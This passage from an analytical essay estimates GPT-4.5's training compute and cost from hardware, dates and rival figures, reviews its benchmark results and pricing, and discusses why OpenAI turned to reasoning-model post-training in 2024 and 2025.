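The 80% range for GPT-4.5's training compute is therefore about 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP, a factor of 3.0, with a central value of 2.3e26. The range is 6 to 19 times GPT-4's training compute, and the central value is 11 times.

The inputs are probably not quite independent. The most likely connection is between cluster size and run length, and it would narrow the range further. A developer that has decided how much compute to use will finish sooner on a larger cluster, so large clusters tend to go with short runs. OpenAI was aiming for a tenfold increase over GPT-4. At 35% utilization, that takes about 70 days on 100,000 H100s, or about 140 days on 50,000. Running 100,000 H100s for 165 days would have used more than twice that much compute.

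The range leaves out uncertainty about utilization. The central value would fall to 1.0e26 at 15%, the lowest rate Epoch has assumed for pretraining, and rise to 3.3e26 at 50%. The slow start and frequent early failures suggest a rate below Meta's, and if the site was still growing in May 2024, the run also did not have all its chips from the first day. Lower-precision training would raise the estimate. OpenAI mentioned work on it when it launched the model, and if it used FP8 throughout, the chips could have done about 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, by NVIDIA's measurements. The central value would then be about 3.5e26.

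### Cost

The same inputs can be converted to dollars without any assumption about utilization. The smallest cluster and shortest run come to 86 million H100-hours, or $130 million at $1.50 an hour. The largest cluster and longest run come to 396 million H100-hours, or $1.2 billion at $3 an hour. These extremes exaggerate the range even more than they did for compute, because three inputs have to be low or high together. Combining the three spreads in the same way gives a central cost of about $390 million and an 80% range of roughly $200 million to $750 million.

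In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that xAI's Grok 4 had cost around $500 million to train and that it expected the cost of GPT-4.5 to be slightly lower. To illustrate how small a share post-training took, the same article gave figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining and $2 million for its post-training. If that share is about right, the final run was almost entirely pretraining, and estimates for GPT-4.5 hardly change if they leave out post-training.

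The leaked cost of GPT-4 was $63 million, so at the central estimate GPT-4.5 cost about six times as much and used about eleven times the compute. An H100 at $2 an hour costs twice what the leak assumed for an A100, but it is more than three times as fast.

These are rental prices for the final run alone. Buying the equipment costs much more, but the cluster remains available for other work afterward. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs cost more than $4 billion, while renting that many H100s for 165 days at $2 an hour would cost about $800 million.

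*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (Axios, 2025) quotes Altman calling GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model", but this is weak evidence of its training cost because the model was also expensive to run. Fortune reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 2.5 times GPT-4's launch prices of $30 and $60. These prices suggest that GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4, but they don't show how much larger, because prices also depend on profit margins, demand and the chips in use.

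### Rival estimates

Other estimates range from 3 to almost 30 times GPT-4. The table converts them all to FLOP, taking GPT-4 as 2.1e25.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from test scores | 6.4e25 | 3 | Curves of benchmark score against compute |
| Interconnects, from its active parameters | 9.4e25 | 4.5 | 600 billion active parameters, twice GPT-4's tokens |
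| Interconnects, headline ratio | 2.1e26 | 10 | Five times the parameters, twice the data |
| Epoch AI's chips and days, at 35% utilization | 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 | 6 to 19 | Satellite images and probable dates |
| Epoch AI's cost comparison with Grok 4 | 2.5e26 to 3.1e26 | 12 to 15 | $400 million to $500 million at $2 per H100-hour |
| An independent forecaster, in BF16 | 3e26 | 14 | 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% |
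| The same forecaster, in FP8 | 6e26 | 29 | The same run at twice the peak speed |

The lowest figure, 6.4e25 FLOP, deserves the least weight, because Epoch's benchmark method is imprecise and untested at this scale. It is also hard to reconcile with the hardware. At 35% utilization, 40,000 H100s would have reached it in 54 days, but the shortest run that Epoch considered likely was 90 days. A 90-day run on that cluster would imply 21% utilization, and a larger cluster would imply even less.

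Epoch does not seem to have had much confidence in its test-score estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 either. In the same list, Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP and explains that it could be comparable in scale to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch's later cost comparison also implies more than 1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, even the $200 million in its illustration would buy 1.2e26 FLOP. The test-score estimate was probably too low because GPT-4.5 scored modestly for its size.

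Lambert's estimate looks like an independent count of parameters and tokens, but he started from the tenfold increase. He cited existing estimates that GPT-4.5 took about an order of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, and split that factor into five times the parameters and twice the data. He said that he had no leaked information and that readers should allow for large errors. His parameter counts do not quite produce the factor of ten. He gives GPT-4 about 200 billion active parameters and GPT-4.5 about 600 billion, which is only three times as many. With twice GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives:

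6 × 600e9 × 26e12 = 9.4e25 FLOP

To reach 2.1e26 with the same tokens, GPT-4.5 would need about 1,350 billion active parameters.

The forecaster who expected GPT-5 in late 2025 at the earliest calculated the two highest figures from hardware. He combined Epoch's largest cluster with its shortest run and a slightly higher utilization to get 3.1e26 FLOP, which is within the 80% range from Epoch's inputs. He got 6e26 by doubling the peak speed for FP8 and keeping utilization at 40%. Using the measured speedup of about 1.5 instead would give about 4.7e26.

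He then asked what model would make the best use of about 5e26 FLOP. He assumed that each token passes through one-eighth of the parameters and that the ideal amount of data is 120 tokens per active parameter. Substituting 120 × N for the tokens, where N is the number of active parameters, gives:

6 × N × 120N = 5e26, so N ≈ 830 billion

The total would be about 7 trillion parameters, close to Lambert's 5 to 7 trillion. The two compute estimates differ by a factor of five mainly because one implies about 100 trillion training tokens and the other 26 trillion. OpenAI's staff said in the video that, for some aspects of the data, GPT-4.5 was the first model limited more by data than by compute. This counts somewhat against 100 trillion tokens, although a developer can train on the same text several times and each pass adds to the total. Counting operations cannot narrow the range without a token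 count from OpenAI.

The estimate from chips and days should get the most weight, because satellite images and dates are evidence about the run itself. Its weak points are the link to Goodyear and the unknown utilization. OpenAI's tenfold target separately supports it. GPT-4 used 25,000 A100s, so ten times its compute over the same number of days would take about 79,000 of the faster H100s, well inside Epoch's range. Andrej Karpathy's statement that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute is weaker evidence than it seems, because he left OpenAI in February 2024, before the run began, and may have been repeating the naming rule. GPT-4's own compute is also uncertain, so ten times that amount could be anything from 9e25 to 4e26 FLOP.

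A reasonable central estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about 2e26 FLOP, and the true value is probably within a factor of two. A total below 1e26 would require a small cluster and a short run, or unusually low utilization. A total above 5e26 would require nearly every input to be at its highest, or FP8 training on a very large cluster.

### OpenAI's largest run at the time

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it called the model its "largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT-4.5*, 2025). In the accompanying system card, a safety document, OpenAI (2025) called it the "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and said that it scaled up pretraining beyond GPT-4o. Rapha Gontijo Lopes, an OpenAI employee, called it "(probably) the largest model in the world", as Willison noted.

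"Largest" most naturally means the number of parameters, which is not the same as training compute. To get a model that is good for its size and cheap to run, a developer can train a small model on far more text than is ideal, which can take as much compute as training a larger one. SemiAnalysis describes GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as such models. The system card's statement about pretraining is therefore better evidence of training compute than the word "largest".

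Outside estimates also put GPT-4.5's training compute well above GPT-4o's. Epoch's 80% range for GPT-4o is 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, while its inputs for GPT-4.5 give at least 1.1e26 at 35% utilization, more than twice the top of that range. The forecaster who put GPT-4.5 at 3e26 thought GPT-4o might have taken as much as 1e26, because Microsoft probably had a building with about 32,000 H100s ready in time. Others disputed this, arguing that OpenAI was short of chips and that the extra training would have brought little benefit. Even at 1e26, GPT-4o would have used only a third of the compute he estimated for GPT-4.5. On Epoch's assumptions, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models also used less than GPT-4.5, because training them added at most 30% to the compute of their base models, which Epoch presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

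Gontijo Lopes' claim about the whole world is harder to support if it refers to compute. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6e26 FLOP to train, and it rates that estimate as high-precision. This is about twice the central figure for GPT-4.5 and close to the highest total from Epoch's inputs. Lambert bet that GPT-4.5 was much bigger than Grok 3, but he was comparing the size of the models, and he could be right even if xAI used more compute.

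## What "ten times GPT-4" meant and what it bought

The hardware evidence indicates that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI staff also used the number ten when comparing the two models, but some applied it to compute, some to efficiency, and in one case it described how smart the model was meant to be. Algorithms improved between the two runs, so a run with ten times the raw compute is far larger than one with ten times the effective compute, which also counts the gain from better algorithms.

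### The system card and the deleted line

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and its system card on 27 February 2025. In the section on tests for dangerous capabilities, it wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) but was its largest language model, "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 knew more and wrote better than earlier models, but scored below its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on most of these tests.

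The document leaked before the announcement, according to The Verge, and OpenAI deleted its "not a frontier model" line within hours of the release. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, opens with a 2:40 p.m. Pacific time update about the deletion. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, also reported it and said the reasons were unclear. Interconnects noted that the line was missing from the version OpenAI linked in its launch post.

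It is less clear whether OpenAI also removed the efficiency claim, which was in the same sentence. The Verge quoted the whole passage and then wrote that OpenAI had removed "this mention", which could mean the whole passage or only the frontier remark. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *On GPT-4.5* that OpenAI removed the sentence, which would include the efficiency claim if he meant that literally. Either way, OpenAI did not publicly call the claim wrong.

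Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, drew attention to the remark that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model because OpenAI has made safety commitments that apply only to frontier models. A developer could exempt its largest model from such commitments by declaring it "not frontier". Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to state that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that any later model trained on more compute than its predecessors would automatically count as one. He accepted the finding that GPT-4.5 posed no new risks and objected only to the label.

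### What the factor of ten could refer to

Literally, better "computational efficiency" means more result per operation. The phrase could mean that OpenAI's newer methods could match GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, in which case the tenfold gain is purely algorithmic and any increase in raw compute comes on top of it. It could also be a clumsy way of describing a tenfold increase in effective compute, or even in raw compute. It can't refer to the cost of running the model, since OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as it had for GPT-4.

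Mark Chen's explanation of the name is similarly ambiguous, because he mentioned compute and efficiency improvements together. According to Deciphr AI, the team said in the April 2025 video that its goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Smartness has no unit, so "ten times smarter" cannot be a measurement. The nearest measurable quantity is effective compute, because test scores follow it closely.

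Other remarks refer more plainly to hardware. Lockwood quotes Tootoonchian, who was explaining why OpenAI trained across several clusters, as speaking of "aiming for another 10x jump". OpenAI wrote in its launch post that "every new order of magnitude of compute" brings novel capabilities, without mentioning efficiency in that sentence. But earlier in the post, it attributed GPT-4.5 to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations".

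The two readings can be compared with some arithmetic. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, about 1.75 years later. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is a gain of nearly 3x a year. At 3x a year, the gain between the two runs would be:

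3^1.75 ≈ 6.8

Reaching ten times GPT-4's effective compute would then have taken only 10 / 6.8 ≈ 1.5 times its raw compute, or about 3e25 FLOP. Ten times GPT-4's raw compute would have given 10 × 6.8 ≈ 70 times its effective compute.

The rate of 3x a year is uncertain. Epoch's 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to about 5.3x to 1.8x a year. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had reached about 4x a year. The table applies these rates to the 1.75 years between the runs.

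| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over 1.75 years | Raw compute needed for 10x effective compute | Effective compute from 10x raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 2.8x | 3.5x GPT-4 | 28x GPT-4 |
| 3x | 6.8x | 1.5x GPT-4 | 68x GPT-4 |
| 4x | 11x | 0.9x GPT-4 | 113x GPT-4 |
| 5.3x | 18x | 0.5x GPT-4 | 184x GPT-4 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 4x a year or faster, OpenAI could have reached ten times GPT-4's effective compute with a smaller run than GPT-4's. That is very hard to reconcile with what the team described. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s had the peak speed of about 7,900 H100s, so even a run with 1.5 times GPT-4's compute over the same number of days would have needed only about 11,500 H100s, and OpenAI would not have had to spread it over several clusters. On the smallest cluster Epoch thought likely, 40,000 H100s at 35% utilization, that run would have taken 26 days, while the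 shortest likely duration was 90 days.

The hardware evidence therefore favors ten times GPT-4's raw compute and well over ten times its effective compute. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a run using 3.5 times GPT-4's compute would have taken 62 days on the smallest cluster, less time than Epoch thought likely.

The figure of 70 is much less certain than the figure of ten. Epoch's rate is an average over many models from many developers, and OpenAI's own gain could have been higher or lower. The rate may also overstate the gain OpenAI could get in a run of this size, because most of the models were smaller and not every improvement works at larger scale.

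The comparison also changes if the baseline is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, around the time the GPT-4.5 run began. If GPT-4o used 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, as Epoch estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 4 to 20 times as much raw compute. Its advantage in effective compute was probably not much larger, because GPT-4o already had most of the algorithmic gains made since GPT-4. The ratio to GPT-4o is more useful for judging GPT-4.5's results because OpenAI's launch post compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, not the original GPT-4.

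### Test results

The table combines scores from OpenAI's launch post and its system card. The o3-mini scores are from its high-effort setting, and OpenAI did not report scores for some combinations.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | – | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 9.3% | 36.7% | – | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | – | 81.1% |
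| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | – | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | – | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), correct | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47% | 15% |
| PersonQA (facts about people), correct | 28% | 78% | 55% | – |
| PersonQA, invented answers | 52% | 19% | 20% | – |

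GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. Its largest gains in factual recall came on PersonQA and SimpleQA, where it also beat the reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and o1 invented answers to PersonQA questions at nearly the same rate, but GPT-4.5 got many more right. Apparently, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about a quarter of the questions, compared with 3% for GPT-4.5. Despite its greater knowledge, GPT-4.5 was still unreliable and answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

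o3-mini, a much cheaper model, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Lancer, however, GPT-4.5 solved three times as many tasks as o3-mini. Some outside testers also found GPT-4.5 better at coding than its SWE-bench score suggests. Scott Wu, the head of the coding-agent company Cognition, described its improvements over o1 and GPT-4o on his company's tests as "massive".

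OpenAI also asked human testers to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question, with the highest rate on professional queries. Chen gave Kantrowitz higher, rounded figures of 60% for everyday use and "almost" 70% for productivity and knowledge work. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster, argued that 63% was not a small margin, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. In the Elo system, which converts win rates into rating points, 63% corresponds to a lead of about 94 points and 70% to about 147.

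There is little direct evidence on how GPT-4.5 compared with the original GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy's first impression was that the step was similar to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with everything about 20% better and no single large leap. He then posted both models' answers to the same five prompts and asked readers to choose between them. According to Mowshowitz, readers preferred GPT-4's answer on four of the five. Five prompts are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that casual users found it hard to notice the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

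METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do without human help, had access to an earlier saved version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It measured a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning that the model could complete tasks of that length half the time. GPT-4.5's general results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1. METR described its experiments as quick, and it used supporting software optimized for o1, which may have put GPT-4.5 at a disadvantage.

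### Price and withdrawal

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison listed o1 at $15 and $60, and GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. The price gap with o1 overstates the difference in cost per answer, because o1 also writes long chains of reasoning, which count as output. GPT-4.5's input price was 30 times GPT-4o's, and that ratio is closer to a real difference in running costs.

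Only part of that difference reflects the size of the model. In the LessWrong forum thread *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, the forecaster who put GPT-4.5 at 3e26 FLOP and GPT-4o at 1e26 tried to explain the factor of 30. If GPT-4o was a small model trained on far more text than ideal and GPT-4.5 was not, GPT-4.5 would have about five times as many active parameters. Higher profit margins and less optimized software could add up to another factor of four. He attributed the rest to weak demand, because a model with few users costs more to run per token. Another commenter disputed this, partly because it implied that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on less text than GPT-4o.

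When GPT-4.5 launched, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" and could offer the model only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan until it added tens of thousands more GPUs the following week. OpenAI also said it was unsure whether to keep the model in its API, which lets other companies' software use it, because it had to balance current services against building future models.

Altman later said that users had emailed him to ask OpenAI never to withdraw GPT-4.5, which he had not seen with any earlier model. In April 2025, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it would phase GPT-4.5 out of the API in favor of GPT-4.1, according to Wikipedia's article on the model. OpenAI evidently thought its chips had better uses than serving the small group of users who valued GPT-4.5 highly.

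### Whether returns to pretraining had fallen

Kantrowitz asked Chen whether adding compute and data at this size still improved models as much as before. Chen answered, "we are seeing the same returns." He said that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude.

Such projections come from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's size, data and compute and how well it predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. OpenAI's team measured it on text kept out of the training data, and said that the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's perplexity or the projection, so outsiders must rely on Chen's word and on benchmark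 scores.

TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a machine-written summary of a talk show, also argues that GPT-4.5 followed the scaling laws. One test is GPQA, where Denain found a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. Meta's Llama 3 models offer a cleaner comparison because one developer trained them with similar methods, so differences in their scores mainly reflect raw compute. Meta reported about 33% for the 8B model, 47% for the 70B and 51% for the 405B. The 405B scored 18 points higher than the 8B with 53 times the compute, a gain of between 10 and 11 points per tenfold increase.

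GPT-4.5 scored 17.8 points higher than GPT-4o. If it used 4 to 20 times GPT-4o's compute, Denain's rate predicts a gain of:

12 × log₁₀(4) = 7 points, to 12 × log₁₀(20) = 16 points

The actual gain was above the whole range and much larger than the 4 points Meta got from six times the compute between its 70B and 405B models. On this test, GPT-4.5 shows no sign that returns had fallen.

One test is weak evidence, though. Benchmark scores follow an S-curve, so a model in the steep middle gains more per tenfold increase in compute than the average rate suggests. Post-training may also explain some of the improvement. OpenAI attributed the scores to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining, but in the same post it described new techniques for training large models on data from smaller ones. If the smaller models were good at science questions, GPT-4.5 could have learned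 some of that skill from them. No similar rate is available for SWE-bench, where the gain was only 7 points.

People who thought returns had fallen were mostly judging GPT-4.5 against what they had expected. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that OpenAI had intended the model to be GPT-5, but it never showed the across-the-board improvement they associated with that name. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called it "a nothing burger". One commenter in the LessWrong thread found GPT-4.5 better than GPT-4o on all four of his own benchmarks, but thought that without reasoning models, people would have been talking about a slowdown in AI.

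Their view is compatible with Chen's. Under the scaling laws, each equal improvement takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so the gain from each tenfold increase can stay the same while the gain per dollar falls steeply. A developer can tolerate this while runs are cheap. GPT-4.5 probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and by the time it came out, reasoning models offered larger gains in math and coding for much less compute. Commercial evidence such as GPT-4.5's price and its withdrawal from the API suggests that the same tenfold step had become poor value for OpenAI, but doesn't show that the scaling laws had stopped working.

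### Data as the new limit

OpenAI's team said in the video that one obstacle to continuing along the same curve was that data now limited its best models more than compute did. The team expected progress to depend increasingly on data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. According to Deciphr AI, a speaker said there is a limit to how deep an insight the current type of model can gain from its data, and that people learn far more from much less data.

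The reason is that, under the scaling laws, the ideal number of training tokens grows roughly in proportion to the active parameters. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many of each. If GPT-4 used 13 trillion tokens, a model with ten times its compute would ideally use about 41 trillion, and one with a hundred times its compute about 130 trillion. A developer that runs out of good text can still use more compute, but each additional operation improves the model less than the scaling laws predict.

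The team also suggested that progress needs so much text because the useful concepts in the data are sparse and follow a power law, so a few appear constantly and most appear very rarely. A model learns common facts early, but each further batch of rare ones requires many times more text. This fits GPT-4.5's results, since PersonQA and SimpleQA test knowledge of details that seldom appear in text.

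GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff is October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's, which is consistent with OpenAI having reused much of the same text but doesn't prove it. Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text more than once. The forecaster who estimated the model's size thought that training five times on 30 trillion tokens would be almost as good as training once on 150 trillion different tokens of the same quality. OpenAI's staff hoped to combine many small improvements in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there". It would take about six improvements of 20%, or twelve of 10%, to replace the 3.2-fold increase in data that another tenfold step calls for.

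Tootoonchian said another tenfold step would need fault tolerance, the ability to keep a run going when chips fail. A speaker quoted in TBPN Digest thought a model ten times the size of GPT-4.5 would be too expensive to train in 2025 and probably impossible to serve to users, but that better algorithms and chips would make one feasible within a few years.

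## Why OpenAI put its effort into post-training, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, around the time the GPT-4.5 run probably ended, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI most likely built o1 by giving GPT-4o further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning gave the company a second way to improve its models, and for about a year it was much cheaper than a larger pretraining run.

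OpenAI had been looking for such a method since before GPT-4.5. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the search in *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, an August 2025 interview published by Latent Space. After training GPT-4, staff met to discuss why a model that could answer almost any question was still not a general intelligence. Their main answer was that it was unreliable, because it had never tried out its ideas and learned from the results. They had about ten ideas for fixing this, and most failed. If his account is right, OpenAI's turn to reasoning was not a reaction to disappointment with GPT-4.5.

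### What a threefold increase cost

Before o1, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that with the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pretraining would cost an extra $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training.

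Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. It illustrates this with round figures for GPT-4.5 and a smaller model of equal ability:

GPT-4.5 with older post-training: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

Smaller model with new post-training: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The second model costs about a ninth as much. The dollar amounts are illustrative and cover the final run but not the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and warns that it depends on the benchmark.

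The factor of ten probably comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It uses the same kind of curve that Epoch uses to estimate compute from benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it had, although training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o. Other benchmarks, and a similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models, gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10.

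Part of that gain comes from the longer reasoning a model does each time it answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, and found them roughly equal. Because the effects multiply, a tenfold gain means each contributed a factor of about 3.2 (√10). Training alone would therefore have reduced the $200 million cost of pretraining to about $63 million. The rest of the saving comes with higher running costs, because extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

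The gains also varied by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed no improvement from reasoning, and tests of creative writing and photo location showed very little. Mathematics improved most, probably because a computer can easily check the answers. Programs are also easy to check, and OpenAI most needed to catch up in coding.

### The tenfold step from o1 to o3

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI's presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis had measured total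 training compute, a model with so little would hardly have been able to solve any AIME problems. All the versions had probably been through full pretraining and differed only in the reinforcement learning that followed.

OpenAI gave no absolute numbers. Epoch AI estimated the reinforcement learning behind three reasoning models whose developers disclosed more:

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Share of the base model's pretraining |
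|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6e23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | 1.5e23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4e19 | under 0.01% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the best guide to o1's training compute because the two models had very similar scores. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's models are less useful for comparison because the companies first trained them on reasoning written by other models, including R1 and o3-mini, so they needed less reinforcement learning of their own.

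If o1 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as R1, that was 1.6% of the 3.8e25 FLOP that Epoch estimated for training GPT-4o, and o3's tenfold increase brought it to 16%. On these rough numbers, both steps took little compute compared with training a new model of GPT-4o's size, but another tenfold increase would have taken 6e25 FLOP, more than all of GPT-4o's training.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the same situation in January 2025. He wrote that raising the reinforcement-learning budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. Epoch AI points out that he was presumably guessing about his competitors' spending. Epoch later cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from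 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months.

### Why OpenAI did not post-train GPT-4.5

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger pretrained model than GPT-4o, which it already had, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Developers have to experiment to find which problems, scoring methods and settings work, and each trial takes longer on a large model because it writes out its attempts more slowly. Brockman said that a model may try a single task 10,000 times.

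The compute for those attempts grows with the number of active parameters. One forecaster estimates that GPT-4.5 has about five times as many as GPT-4o. Repeating o3's reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5 would then take around 3e25 FLOP, more than all of GPT-4's training, and every experiment would also take five times as much compute as on GPT-4o.

The available chips made this harder. The same forecaster estimated that GPT-4.5 has about 7 trillion parameters in total, which take up 7 terabytes in an 8-bit format. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of memory, so OpenAI would have to split the model across at least five servers to write a single answer. NVIDIA's newer 72-chip racks have 13.7 terabytes and could hold the whole model, but they reached developers in large numbers only during 2025.

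Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the data to keep post-training the smaller model until its total training compute reached GPT-4.5's level. Reinforcement learning needs problems that are hard but not impossible for the model and have answers that can be scored, and people have to find or write them. When Latent Space asked Brockman whether this was the bottleneck, he said the bottleneck was always compute, because a model can learn a great deal from ten or a hundred tasks if it tries each one often enough.

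However, Brockman also said that o3 had trained on self-contained tasks, which made it excellent at programming contests but didn't reflect how people write software. For GPT-5, OpenAI spent a long time watching people use its models in coding tools and fed their comments back into training. A few tasks may be enough to teach one skill, but a model that works in other people's messy code needs many kinds of tasks, and collecting them takes months.

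Competition from Anthropic left OpenAI short of time. Latent Space dates Anthropic's lead in coding to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic extended that lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May, and its annual revenue climbed to about $5 billion. At the beginning of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an AI software engineer by the end of the year. Many people had also been waiting for a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Transformer argues that OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but that this pressure led it to choose the better reasoning model it could finish by the summer.

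A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, which matters more for reasoning models because they generate so many tokens. At GPT-4.5's launch price, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost a customer $1.50, compared with 10 cents at GPT-4o's price. Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it.

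All of this is reasoning from outside OpenAI. The closest thing to confirmation is a remark Mark Chen made shortly before GPT-5's launch. According to a transcript published by CEO Interviews, he called it one of the first OpenAI models to combine the pretraining and reasoning paradigms. His remark is consistent with Epoch's explanation, but it doesn't indicate how large GPT-5 was.

### Whether larger pretraining had disappointed

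Press reports in autumn 2024 gave a simpler explanation. According to Transformer, headlines announced that scaling was dead, because AI companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs to justify the cost. The reports relied on unnamed employees, who described only modest gains from runs well beyond GPT-4's size. If the reports were right, OpenAI moved to post-training because larger pretraining runs were no longer worth the cost, and the shift would be permanent.

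It is more plausible that GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI than that it failed. OpenAI completed the run and released the model, and its gain over GPT-4o on GPQA was at least as large as expected from the extra compute. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. This was his own interpretation, and he did not claim inside knowledge.

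Skeptics also point out that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, its most expensive model, from the API within months and never released a reasoning version of it. If it did so because a reasoning version would have been too slow or too expensive, they argue, that is itself a reason to doubt very large models. The argument has some force, but it doesn't follow that the extra compute had stopped improving the model. With limited chips, a company would make the same choice even if GPT-4.5 had met every projection, as long as reinforcement learning on a small model gave larger gains for the same money.

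Former and current heads of research at OpenAI preferred this second reading. Bob McGrew, who had left the company, posted that pretraining "isn't dead" and was waiting for reasoning to catch up to "log-linear returns". He meant the point at which each further gain from reasoning, as from pretraining, takes a constant multiple of compute. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he named scaled pretraining as one of three foundations of general AI and predicted that reasoning would define 2025. According to a summary by CEO Interviews, Chen also defended pretraining, arguing that researchers had overcome earlier bottlenecks. His view is weaker evidence than McGrew's because he was defending his own company's plans.

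### Shortages of data and chips

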